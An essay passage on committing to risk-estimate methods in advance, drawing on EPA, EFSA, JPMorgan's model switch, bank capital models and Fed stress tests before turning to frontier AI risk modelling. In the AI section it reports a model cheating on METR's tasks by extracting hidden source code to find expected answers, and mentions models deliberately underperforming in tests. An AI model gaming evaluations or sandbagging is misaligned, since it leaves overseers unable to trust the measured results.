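Agencies can also hold on to a default for too long. The EPA assumed by default that no dose of a cancer-causing substance is completely safe. For chloroform, which forms when water companies disinfect drinking water with chlorine, the evidence suggested that tumours appeared only at doses high enough to kill cells. In early 1998 the EPA said it was considering a goal of 300 parts per billion for drinking water, but at the end of the year it set the goal at zero. An industry group sued, and in 2000 a federal appeals court struck down the zero goal because the law required the agency to use the best available science. The industry had an interest in the outcome but was right about the evidence, so judging a proposed departure from a default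 only by who asked for it will sometimes mean rejecting a correction.

### Protocols for food safety

Defaults cover recurring questions. For questions specific to one assessment, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) asks its scientists to write a protocol first. Under its 2023 guidance, they do this in two steps, turning the request into questions they can answer and then choosing the methods for answering them.

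The first step uses a checklist called APRIO, which stands for agent, pathway, receptor, intervention and output. If asked whether caffeine is safe, for example, scientists might use the checklist to narrow the question to how much caffeine (the agent) in energy drinks (the pathway) raises the blood pressure (the output) of teenagers (the receptor). If the request concerned an intervention, such as a limit on can size, the question would include that too. Specifying the question in this way serves the same purpose as naming a primary outcome in a drug trial.

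EFSA has justified its protocols in the same way that psychologists justify pre-registration. According to the Food Packaging Forum's summary of a 2020 draft of the framework, EFSA expected that deciding on methods early would prevent bias and stop scientists from forming hypotheses after the results are known.

EFSA's assessment of bisphenol A, a chemical used in some plastics and can linings, shows how much a protocol can leave unsettled. EFSA published the protocol in 2017 and concluded in 2023 that people could safely take in only 0.2 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight a day, 20,000 times less than its previous limit. Having published the protocol first makes it hard to accuse EFSA of inventing its method to justify this result. But Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment reviewed much of the same research and arrived at a limit 1,000 times higher than EFSA's. One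 of the main disagreements, which the protocol could not resolve, was whether an increase in a type of immune cell in mice indicated harm to people.

The protocols do not cover the assessments in which companies have the most at stake. According to EFSA, the guidance is for "generic mandates", meaning scientific advice that does not concern an application to sell a regulated product, though companies may find it useful when they prepare an application. European Union law partly fills this gap. Since March 2021, it has required companies to notify EFSA of the studies they commission to support an application before those studies begin. A company that runs three safety studies can therefore no longer submit only the most favourable one without EFSA knowing about the others. If a company leaves out a notified study without a good reason, EFSA will not accept the application as valid until the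 company supplies the missing results, and will then wait six months before starting the assessment.

### JPMorgan's new model

Banks estimate risks every day, and many of those estimates have to stay under a limit. A common estimate is *value at risk*, the loss that a set of investments should exceed only on a stated small share of days. If a bank's one-day value at risk at the 95% level is $100 million, the bank expects to lose more than $100 million on about one trading day in 20. The figure doesn't show how much more the bank could lose on those days.

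The bank calculates it from past price movements and has to choose how many years of prices to use, how much weight to give recent ones, and how to treat investments that rarely trade. These are analyst's choices, like the number of attackers in the cyber example.

JPMorgan Chase's chief investment office invested the bank's spare deposits. By January 2012, traders in its London branch had built up large bets on whether groups of companies would default on their debts. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), these bets pushed both the office and the whole bank over their value-at-risk limits in the middle of that month. Executives temporarily raised the bank's limit from $125 million to $140 million.

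At the end of January the office switched to a new model, and its value at risk fell from $132 million to $66 million, though the traders had sold nothing to reduce it. They then increased their bets, whose face value rose from $51 billion to $157 billion over the first three months of the year. The bank eventually lost at least $6.2 billion on them.

The bank had legitimate reasons to develop the new model. It had started work in 2011, partly to prepare for new international rules, and its analysts believed that the old model exaggerated the risk. But before the bank approved the new model, staff told managers to expect it to lower the risk estimate by 44%. The Senate investigators concluded, in a passage quoted by Common Dreams (2013), that the bank had "hurriedly adopted" the model while the office was over its limits. They also found that staff had often attacked the accuracy of risk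 measures and proposed changes that would lower them.

In January 2013, JPMorgan's own task force reported an error in the new model. The model ran on spreadsheets, and staff copied data between them by hand. One step divided a change in rates by the sum of the old and new rates, when the modeller had meant to divide by their average. The sum is twice the average, so this halved the apparent change and made the investments look less volatile than they were. Staff found the error in May 2012, after the losses had prompted a review. They had searched much harder for faults in the old model, which gave a higher risk estimate, than in the new one.

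The bank already had a group that approved new models. The task force reported that the investment office had pressed this group to finish quickly, and that the pressure may have made the reviewers more willing to overlook flaws. They had tested the model on very little past data. In May the bank returned to the old model and corrected its published figure for the office's average value at risk in the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

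The Los Angeles Times (2013) reports that the Senate investigators also criticised the bank's federal regulator for failing to discover and properly investigate the trades. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the subcommittee, said the trading operation had hidden losses and misinformed the public. No rule about models would have prevented all of the deliberate concealment he alleged. But if a new model could not take effect while the office was over its limit, or if the bank had to report risk figures from both the old and new models for several months, the traders could not have used the switch to make room for more bets.

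### Whether banks' models understate risk in general

JPMorgan is one case, famous for the size of its loss. Economists have looked for the same behaviour across many banks.

Regulators require a bank to hold *capital*, money from its owners that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The bank multiplies each loan by a *risk weight* and must hold capital equal to at least 8% of the total. For $100 million of loans, a weight of 50% requires $4 million of capital, and a weight of 35% requires $2.8 million. From 2007, an international agreement called Basel II allowed European banks with approved models to calculate the weights from their own estimates of how likely each borrower was to default. A lower estimate of risk therefore freed money that the bank could lend or pay to its shareholders.

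Behn, Haselmann and Vig, in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied how German banks responded to the new system. The banks moved their loans to it in stages, so a bank might have some loans under its own models and others under the old standard weights at the same time. The economists could therefore compare loans that had gone through the same recession. Actual default rates on loans under the banks' models exceeded the models' estimates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. These loans also had higher default rates and higher losses than loans under the standard weights, but lower risk weights.

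The study's most revealing evidence is that banks charged higher interest rates on the loans they had made under the models. This suggests that the staff who set the rates knew the risk was higher than the figure the bank gave to the regulator. Bad luck in a recession could explain why an estimate turned out too low, but not why the same bank assumed a higher risk when it set the interest rate.

In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng counted the days on which large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe lost more than their stated value at risk. The number of such days rose substantially in the quarter after a bank's capital fell. Banks therefore tended to understate their risk when they were weakest and had the most to gain from doing so.

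Turbulent markets might produce the same pattern, since they reduce a bank's capital and also cause unusual losses. Begley and colleagues tested this using a point in the rules where the reward for underreporting changes sharply, and found that the banks' behaviour changed there too. In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos avoided the problem by studying large loans that several American banks had made jointly. Each bank had to estimate the same borrower's chance of default, and the banks with less capital gave lower estimates.

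These studies do not show how much of the bias was deliberate, because they contain no direct evidence of what the people who made the estimates intended. Together they are better evidence of bias than physicists have for their own field, where Klein and Roodman had to rely on measurements that were too close to earlier values.

### Approval of models and of changes

Regulators still let banks use their own models, but limit how they use them. A bank needs permission before it can use a model to calculate its capital, and again before it makes important changes. The details of the rule on changes matter because JPMorgan's model was a change to an existing method.

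Under rules that the European Commission adopted in 2014, a bank needed approval before changing a model of loan risk if the change would reduce its total risk-weighted loans by 1.5% or more, or reduce those covered by the model by 15% or more. An increase of the same size did not need approval. Checking reductions more strictly is reasonable when the bank profits only from reductions. Unless the regulator adds changes together, a bank could still avoid the requirement by making several that each fall just under the thresholds, much as the cyber developer made four cuts of 20%.

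Requiring regulators to approve risk models prevents biased estimates only if the regulators review the models well. Between 2016 and 2021, the European Central Bank re-examined models that regulators had already approved, in 200 investigations at 65 banks, and found more than 5,800 shortcomings. Its corrections raised the risk-weighted assets covered by those models by about €275 billion, or 12%. If the original mistakes had been random, about as many corrections should have lowered the total as raised it. But supervisors may look harder for mistakes that lower risk-weighted assets, so the 12% is not a reliable measure of the banks' bias.

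### Checking estimates against losses

Value at risk is easier to check than most risk estimates, because a bank finds out the next day whether it lost more than the stated figure. In *backtesting*, the bank counts the days when it did, called exceptions, and compares the total with the number the model predicts. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international standards for banks, introduced a simple version in 1996. This version uses a 99% daily measure, so an accurate model should produce an exception on about one day in 100, or 2.5 in a year of 250 trading days.

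Under the original rules, a bank with up to four exceptions faced no penalty and multiplied its value at risk by 3 to calculate its capital requirement. The fifth exception raised the multiplier to 3.4, and it kept rising to 4 at ten exceptions.

The committee set the threshold at five exceptions because even an accurate model sometimes has several in a year by chance. It will have five or more in about 11% of years. This allowance also lets some faulty models through. The table shows the effect of understating value at risk by different amounts, if daily gains and losses follow a bell curve.

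| Understatement | Expected exceptions in 250 days | Chance of avoiding a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 89% |
| 10% | 4.5 | 52% |
| 20% | 7.8 | 11% |
| 50% | 31 | Practically none |

Within a few months, backtesting would catch a model that reported half the true risk, as JPMorgan's apparently did. But a bank that understated its risk by 10% would escape the penalty about half the time. Backtesting is also slow compared with how quickly positions can grow, since JPMorgan's traders tripled theirs in a single quarter.

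Checking risk estimates against later losses works much less well for loans, because a loan can take years to go bad and defaults cluster in recessions. A bank that estimates a 1% chance of default may see almost no defaults for six years and many in the seventh. For a harm expected once a century, it would take centuries to observe enough cases to test the estimate.

### Floors under the models

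A regulator that cannot tell whether a bank's low risk estimate is correct can still limit how much the bank gains from it. In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on an *output floor*, which requires a bank to calculate its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its own models and once with the standard weights. The total it uses may not be lower than 72.5% of the standard figure.

Suppose the standard method gives $100 billion and the bank's models give $80 billion. The bank may use $80 billion. If it then changes its models to give $60 billion, it has to use $72.5 billion, and any further reduction gains it nothing. The floor limits the damage from any mistake or manipulation in the models, though the bank still has an incentive to go from $80 billion to $72.5 billion. The 2017 agreement also set floors under some of the inputs. A bank may not estimate a company's chance of defaulting within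 a year at less than 0.05%.

A floor makes a bank with very safe loans hold more capital than it needs. Once the floor sets its capital requirement, the bank also has less reason to measure risk carefully. It may even move towards riskier loans, since the standard weights treat many different loans alike. These drawbacks are probably acceptable where the estimates are unreliable and the people who make them have a strong interest in the result.

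The European Union began applying the floor in 2025 at 50% of the standard figure. The percentage rises in steps, reaching 55% in 2026 and 72.5% in 2030. In the United States, the largest banks have had to calculate their requirements both ways and meet the higher one. In March 2026, regulators there proposed capital rules that would move large banks to a single set of risk-based requirements, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed's Bowman Outlines Four Principles for Improving Bank Regulation and Supervision*.

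### A test that the regulator runs itself

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, estimates the largest banks' potential losses itself, in a *stress test* that covers banks with at least $100 billion in assets. Every year it sets out a hypothetical severe recession, with figures for unemployment, house prices and other conditions, and uses its own models to project how much each bank would lose.

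The result helps determine how much capital each bank must hold. Suppose a bank's capital would fall from 12% of its risk-weighted assets to 8.8% at the worst point of the imagined recession, a fall of 3.2 percentage points. The Federal Reserve adds a year's planned dividends, say 0.4 points, so the bank must hold a *stress capital buffer* of 3.6% on top of the basic minimum of 4.5%. The buffer cannot be less than 2.5%.

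Barr (2025), in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, recalls that officials first used stress tests in 2009 to restore confidence in the banks during the financial crisis. He worked at the Treasury at the time and is now a Federal Reserve governor. Another governor, Cook (2026), says in *Statement on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* that the annual tests let supervisors warn banks about weaknesses well before they threaten the financial system.

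A bank cannot tune a stress-test model that the Federal Reserve runs, but for years it also could not fully check the model, because the Federal Reserve published only some of the details. Banking groups sued in 2024, complaining that secret models produced volatile and sometimes unjustified requirements (Hintze, 2026). In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish almost all the details. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, supported the change and regretted only that it came after a lawsuit was inevitable, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

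*Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) invited comments on the Federal Reserve's existing stress test models, the changes it planned for 2026, and a new process for the future. According to PolicyRisk's *Fed to Spill Secrets on Bank Stress Tests* (2025), the Fed would publish the models' equations, variables, coefficients, assumptions and known limitations each year. It would also have to seek public comment on important model changes and each year's test scenario before using them.

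### The dispute over publishing models and scenarios

The main argument for publication is accountability. The test decides how many billions of dollars a bank must set aside, and a regulator with a secret model could make mistakes for years, or change its assumptions to get a result it wanted. If the model were public, outside economists could find errors the Federal Reserve's staff had missed. Banks could also plan further ahead, because unannounced changes would no longer make their requirements jump. Each of these reasons would also favour publishing a drug trial's analysis plan.

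Unlike patients in a drug trial, however, banks can change their behaviour to suit the plan. Several of the ten objections in Barr's *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) concern this difference. He expects banks to move into assets whose risk the published models underestimate.

Suppose, for example, that the published model predicts that banks will lose 5% of their commercial property loans in the recession. One bank's own analysts expect it to lose 8% on offices and 2% on warehouses. The bank has $5 billion of each, so the model and the analysts both predict a loss of $500 million. The bank then replaces all its warehouse loans with office loans, which pay more interest. The model still predicts a loss of $500 million, but the analysts now predict $800 million. The model's estimate has become too low, even though nobody has changed the model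 or misreported a loan. A published AI test can fail in a similar way if a developer trains its system on the test.

Barr also expects banks to make temporary changes. A bank might make its accounts look safer on the date the test uses, or buy a hedge (an investment that pays out when others lose) that covers the exact conditions in the scenario but would be hard to keep in a real crisis. He notes that the Federal Reserve acknowledges in its proposal that this behaviour will increase but does not estimate by how much.

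If every bank studies the same published model, they may all buy the assets that score well under it, and a single wrong assumption could then hurt them all at once. Barr calls the wider danger a "model monoculture", in which banks put less effort into their own risk management because only the official model affects their requirements.

### Comments that all point one way

Barr's second objection is that banks' comments will challenge the parts of a model that raise their requirements and not mention the parts that understate the risk. As in the cyber example, the result could be too low even if every accepted objection was correct.

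Barr saw signs of this before any comments had arrived. If the Federal Reserve had used its proposed models of credit, market and operational risk in 2024 or 2025, banks' projected capital ratios would have been about one percentage point higher, equivalent to roughly $115 billion of capital. According to the proposal, a change to the model of banks' income would largely offset this. Barr doubted the offset would last, because the new income model would use banks' own estimates of some income and expenses, which they would have a reason to make more optimistic.

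Anyone may comment, including economists and consumer groups, but few commenters outside the banks have the staff to examine hundreds of equations every year. A regulator could correct for this imbalance by paying an independent group to look only for assumptions that make the estimated losses too small.

Barr's first objection was that models would stop changing, because each improvement would have to go through a long public process while banks invent new products faster. This has happened before. Until 2008 a federal agency tied the capital requirements of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that bought and guaranteed American home loans, to a stress test whose method it had published in full. Frame, Gerardi and Willen found in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015) that the agency never updated the model or its parameters while the rule was in force, and that the fall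 in house prices it assumed was too mild. For both reasons the test badly underestimated mortgage losses when the housing market collapsed, and the government had to take control of both companies. The study is good evidence that a published model can go out of date, but weaker evidence about gaming, because the failures it identifies would have occurred even if the two companies had never tried to exploit the model.

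The new process delayed an update in its first year. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve kept each bank's existing buffer in place until 2027, so that it could calculate new ones with models that the public had reviewed. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* because the usual practice would have been to set new buffers from the 2026 test and the banks' current risks. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that the test still went ahead in June, with 32 banks and largely unchanged models, but it did not alter the banks' requirements. This one-year freeze during a change of system differs from the neglect that Frame and colleagues describe.

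### What could stay hidden

Publishing the model and publishing the scenario create different risks, and a regulator can publish one without the other. A bank needs both to calculate its exact result, but outsiders can check most of the equations without knowing the scenario's hypothetical unemployment rate for next year.

The 2025 proposals partly relied on timing to stop banks from adjusting their investments to the stress test scenario. PolicyRisk describes a plan to assess each bank's investments as they stood on 30 September instead of 31 December. The Federal Reserve would publish the scenario for comment by 15 October, so banks would see the details too late to buy a hedge that would count in the test. This is close to a blind analysis, except that the Federal Reserve hides the scenario from the banks being tested rather than from its own analysts.

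The proposals also included published guides that limit how far each variable in a scenario can vary. Barr argues that these limits make the test easier to game and less able to probe unusual risks. A bank that knows the model and the guides can prepare for most of the scenarios it might face. Once the scenario is published, a bank can also calculate its own result from investments it can no longer change, and use the comment period to argue for changes that would improve that result. Requiring comments on the scenario before banks know which investments count would be safer, but banks could then prepare for the scenario.

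When the Board finalized the 2026 scenarios, Cook, who supports the tests' new direction, conceded that early publication could lead banks to adjust their balance sheets, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*.

### The rules at the end of 2026

The Federal Reserve (2026) announced its final stress test rules on 30 September 2026. The Board approved them by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*), and they largely follow the 2025 proposals. The Federal Reserve must now invite comments every year on the scenarios and on any important change to the models. It has also settled the models for the 2027 test.

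Two of the changes affect how much a bank could gain by arranging its investments to pass. Banks with large trading operations will face two different market shocks each year, and only the one that causes the larger loss will count. A hedge designed for one shock would be of little use if the other caused the larger loss. Starting in 2028, the Federal Reserve will also average each bank's last two results. If a bank's results would give buffers of 5% one year and 3% the next, its requirement will be 4%. Averaging means that only half of a change in a bank's results affects its requirement in the first year, whether the bank has adjusted its investments for a single test or has become much riskier.

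The Federal Reserve expects the rules to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their total, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*. Barr opposed them and said the test would lack credibility and would no longer be an effective way to judge whether the largest banks had enough capital. Neither prediction has been checked against results yet. A useful early sign would be whether banks move into assets for which the published models predict smaller losses than the banks' own models do.

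The banking groups dropped their lawsuit on 3 December (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*). The separate capital rules proposed in March were still pending in mid-November. Barr refused to support them, partly because they and the stress-test changes would together lower large banks' capital requirements (Barr, 2026, *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals*).

Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, has sued over how regulators wrote the proposals, accusing Bowman of meeting secretly with the heads of large banks to manipulate the rules. *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature* (Perera, 2026) reports that she and the Federal Reserve have asked the judge to dismiss the case as premature. The court has not ruled on the accusation. A bank that could shape the official method before the regulator adopted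 it would have much less need to tune its estimates afterwards.

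## Choices a frontier AI risk estimate would have to fix in advance

Frontier AI developers have no official method of this kind to follow, so a developer that wanted to commit itself in advance would have to write its own plan. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, from SaferAI, is a useful guide to what the plan would need to cover. Its six steps are choosing scenarios, modelling each one, estimating the risk without AI, deciding how to measure what an AI system can do, asking experts how that ability changes the risk, and combining the answers.

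A plan can mention all six steps and still leave the developer free to make most of the choices later. Suppose the developer in the cyber example registers this sentence: "We will multiply the likelihood and severity of realistic attacks, using leading benchmarks and expert advice." Any estimate from $8.2 million to $41 million would be consistent with that plan.

### Scenarios

The SaferAI researchers describe a cyber scenario by its attacker, target and type of attack. Attackers range from amateurs to the most capable states, and targets include hospitals and banks. Their lists give 560 combinations, far too many to model. They remove implausible ones, such as an amateur attacking a well-guarded defence site, and favour attacks that have been common. They also look for attacks in which AI could give criminals more skill, speed or a new option.

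Two competent analysts could apply these criteria to the same 560 combinations and choose different scenarios. An analyst who already knew the test results could leave out the attacks the new model was best at. The developer should therefore register the scenarios themselves, and its reasons for rejecting the others, before it tests the model.

The plan also has to say how the acceptance limit applies to several scenarios. Three scenarios with estimated losses of $4 million each would all fall under a $10 million limit, but together they would exceed it. The researchers suggest estimating each scenario's share of the total risk and scaling its limit to match. If ransomware attacks on small firms accounted for 40% of the expected losses, the limit for that scenario would be $4 million. The analyst also chooses the 40%, so it should be in the plan too.

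The researchers acknowledge that their method favours familiar attacks over new ones, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars. They think this is acceptable over 12 months because new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk, but nobody has the records to check that assumption. A developer could reduce the problem by committing to include at least one scenario without precedent.

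### The structure of the model

For deliberate misuse, the researchers multiply the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. They usually divide the chance of success into steps, such as gaining access to a network, running malicious code and collecting files. Narrow steps are easier to judge and show where AI helps most. However, experts judging a broad step can draw on what they know about how often attacks succeed by any route, which is less useful when they have to follow a single route.

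Dividing an attack into more steps can also lower the estimate. Suppose experts would give a whole attack a 20% chance of success. If the analysts split it into five steps and the experts give each one 60%, the product is 7.8%, although none of the five answers looks low. Adding alternative routes can raise the estimate. An attacker with two independent ways into a network, each with a 30% chance of working, has a 51% chance of getting in.

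*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* discloses two simplifications that probably make its estimates too low. The researchers make no allowance for routes they have not modelled or for the likelihood that more criminals will attempt an attack as it becomes easier.

The developer's plan should include the formula and a diagram showing which steps an attacker must complete and which are alternatives. Otherwise, analysts who saw a high total could lower it by adding a step in which the attacker also has to avoid detection. This would make the model look more realistic, even if the experts had already allowed for detection in their earlier answers.

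### The risk without AI

To find out how much risk AI adds, the researchers first estimate how often attacks would succeed without it. They rely on past rates, incident reports and case studies, and ask a specialist to review the figures. To test whether this review would catch a bad estimate, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one ransomware scenario, rewrote the reasons to match and warned the reviewer that some values might be false.

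| Step | Original estimate | False estimate | Reviewer's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high, perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting files | 90% | 25% | Not a significant obstacle for the attacker |

The reviewer objected to all three, and the researchers conclude that their process works, at least for cyber risks. But the changes were large, and he knew to look for them. He suggested 60% for the first step, which is a fifth higher than the original 50%, so he would probably have accepted a figure that someone had moved by a fifth, the size of each revision in the cyber example.

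The plan should specify the sources for the risk without AI, even if experts will review the estimate. It should name the database or survey and the period it covers, and say when the analysts will copy the figures and what they will do if two sources disagree. It should also say whether "without AI" means without any AI or without the new model. For a scenario in which an AI system escapes human control, there is no risk without AI to measure, so the developer would have to estimate the whole risk.

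### Measuring what the model can do

Analysts cannot directly observe how much a new model will help criminals, so they test the model. The SaferAI researchers mostly use *benchmarks*, standard sets of tasks that anyone can run on many models. They choose benchmarks that specialists accept, that resemble a step in the attack, and that the best models still score well below the maximum on. A developer that registers only a benchmark's name can still change most of what determines the score.

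In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR expresses a model's ability as a *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its time horizon depended mainly on how METR scored such attempts.

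| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, so it did not have to invent a rule after seeing the results. It also published the results under alternative rules, and says that none of the figures is a robust measurement. OpenAI had to approve the post, but METR reports that this requirement did not change its conclusions.

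METR's rule suits a test of whether a model can do honest software work. It is less suitable for a cyber risk estimate, because a model that breaks into the testing software has shown a skill that criminals would want. The developer would have to specify in its plan which kinds of cheating count as success. The plan would also need a rule for refusals, because a model that declines to attack a network has failed the task but may still have the skill.

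The score also depends on the *harness*, the software that presents the tasks to the model and manages its memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a newer OpenAI model's scores on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. At the maximum reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. At the same setting, it scored 98.6% with a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories.

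ARC Prize explains that the standard harness compares all models under the same conditions, while the other harness shows what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. When OpenAI launched Astra, it announced the score of 99.9%. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness.

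OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's investigation of that low score. OpenAI found that the standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves when the record grew long. Changing both settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The explanation is convincing, and the company uses the same settings in its own products. But OpenAI looked for a fault because the score was lower than it expected, and it says this was not the first time.

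In a risk estimate, the developer would have the opposite incentive. A company that wanted a low estimate would have little reason to question a harness that gave 62.7%. Criminals can also choose whichever harness works best, so the plan should list several harnesses and require the analysts to use the highest score.

Vaccaro (2026) shows in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* how quickly such choices multiply. She tested AI models for *anchoring*, the tendency to shift an estimate towards a number one has just seen. She combined nine models, three sets of instructions, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for handling extreme answers to make 2,430 versions of one experiment. On her scale, zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from below zero, meaning that estimates moved away from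 the anchor, to above 1.

Vaccaro offers this as an illustration, and the range exaggerates the analyst's freedom, since some of the variation may reflect real differences in how prone the nine models are to anchoring. But a researcher could have picked a few of the versions and truthfully reported that three different models all showed anchoring, or that none did. Each run takes seconds and costs pennies, and the published paper would not mention the others. Horton and colleagues think registration is pointless when experiments are this cheap, whereas Vaccaro thinks it is more necessary.

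In her registration template, researchers state the exact version of the model, the full text of the instructions, the limits on time and output, and the rules for retries and refusals. They also state how many instructions and models they tried in pilot runs before registering, and whether the results influenced their plan. Trying 15 versions of an instruction may be good preparation, but readers need to know if the researchers kept the one that gave the result they expected.

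### The trial with laboratory novices

Researchers can measure an AI system's effect more directly by comparing people who use it with people who do not. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants used harmless materials to try to teach themselves the techniques for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use both the internet and AI models without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

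The registered primary outcome was the share of participants who completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The first group's success rate was 0.79 times the second's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial could not rule out either a large reduction or a more than twofold increase. The researchers had planned the trial's size assuming that about 40% of people with AI and 19% of those without it would succeed. With so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

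The researchers combined the results from all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence, using a statistical model they had not pre-specified. They estimated that AI made a person 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all.

Without a registered plan, a developer could have presented 5.2% against 6.6% as the main result, and a critic could have presented the 1.42. The critic could also have chosen the cell-growing results for participants who attended nearly every session, where 79.7% of those with AI and 62.5% of those without it succeeded. Readers can tell from the registration which comparison Hong and colleagues chose before they knew the answer, and that they turned to the combined model because the first result was so uncertain.

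The primary result is not a better estimate just because it was registered. The combined model uses more of the data and gives a narrower range. It deserves some extra suspicion because the researchers chose it after seeing the results. But they chose it from four candidates by a standard test of predictive accuracy, and the other three gave broadly similar overall estimates.

The record also helps readers judge changes to the plan. Hong and colleagues registered the trial before it began, but registered the detailed analysis plan only after it started. In that plan they replaced their statistical test with one better suited to small numbers. After the trial ended, they reduced by 80% the amount of virus that counted as success, because they had given participants too little DNA to reach the original target. They made both changes while the analysts were still blind to who had used AI.

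A developer using this trial in a risk estimate would have to decide in advance which result to enter. With the registered ratio of 0.79, AI would add no risk. The combined model's estimate for the three core tasks, 1.32, would add about 2 percentage points to the 6.6% success rate without AI, and the upper end of its range, 2.35, would add about 9 points. The developer would also need to specify in the plan how old such evidence may be. The participants used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case.

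### Expert judgements

The SaferAI researchers ask experts to convert test scores into probabilities of harm. The experts consider a benchmark task and imagine a model that can reliably solve that task but nothing harder. They then estimate how likely criminals using that model would be to complete a step of the attack, and repeat this for about five levels of difficulty.

This arrangement suits pre-specification because the experts judge imaginary models at every level, so they can finish before anyone tests the real one. The developer must then keep their answers and not ask again after seeing the score. It must also decide beforehand how to place a model that falls between two levels, or one that solves a hard task but fails an easier one.

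The choice of experts can change a risk estimate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes an experiment in which AI models acted as cybersecurity specialists, each with an invented background. Their answers closely matched those of only one of two groups of human experts. In another comparison, the AI models were much more doubtful than the humans that a model with top marks in a hacking competition would help real criminals. A developer that could see both sets of answers could use the lower one and justify the choice by correctly pointing out that AI experts are cheaper and quicker.

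The plan should name the experts or the rule for selecting them, and specify whether simulated experts count. It should also set rules for the discussion between the experts' first and final estimates. A chair who worked for the developer could spend the whole meeting questioning the highest estimates. A simple rule would be to discuss both the highest and the lowest estimates for every input.

### Combination and uncertainty

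Experts will still disagree after the discussion. Suppose five of them put the added chance of success in the cyber example at 1, 1.5, 2, 3 and 10 percentage points. If the other three inputs keep their first values, the median of 2 points gives an estimate of $8 million and the average of 3.5 points gives $14 million. The acceptance limit is $10 million, so whether the developer may release the model depends on the rule for combining the experts' estimates.

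The SaferAI researchers use the median to start the experts' discussion and a plain average for simulated experts. For the final estimate, a computer repeatedly picks one expert at random, draws a value for every input from the ranges that expert gave, and calculates the result. Because each calculation uses only one expert's answers, an expert who expects high values for every input produces some very high results.

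The outcome is a range of possible losses, which the developer has to compare with a single limit. Suppose the middle estimates of the four inputs multiply to $8 million, and each true value has a 90% chance of lying between half and double its middle estimate. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the results are as follows.

| Figure compared with the limit | Estimated loss | Under $10 million? |
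|---|---|---|
| Median | $8 million | Yes |
| Mean | $11.4 million | No |
| 95th percentile | $32 million | No |

The mean is higher than the median because a few very large losses pull it up. It is the right figure for a limit on expected loss. If the true figure should have only a 5% chance of exceeding the limit, the right figure is the 95th percentile. Both figures also depend on whether the four errors are independent. If the errors always moved together, the mean would be $33 million and the 95th percentile $128 million.

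Even a wide range can omit important risks. The researchers say their ranges describe uncertainty about the average attack, not the variation between attacks, so the ranges probably underestimate risks dominated by rare, enormous losses. The researchers also assume that the tests reveal everything the model can do. If the testers missed some of its abilities, or the model deliberately performed badly, the estimates for every scenario would be too low. The researchers expect this possibility would outweigh every other uncertainty if they included it. The developer should specify in the plan how much to allow for it, since an analyst with an estimate of $9 million has an obvious reason to allow nothing.

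### A specimen plan

The hypothetical cyber developer could register the following plan before it tests the finished version of its next model. The figures and details are invented.

The analysts will estimate how much more loss criminals cause in the 12 months after release by using the model to break into company networks than the same criminals would cause without AI. They will calculate this by multiplying four inputs.

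| Input | Source | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers per year | A named incident database, for the 12 months before registration | Two names count as one group only if the database lists them together. Experts estimate how many groups it misses. |
| Share who use the model | Six named experts | The experts assume the planned price and conditions of access. |
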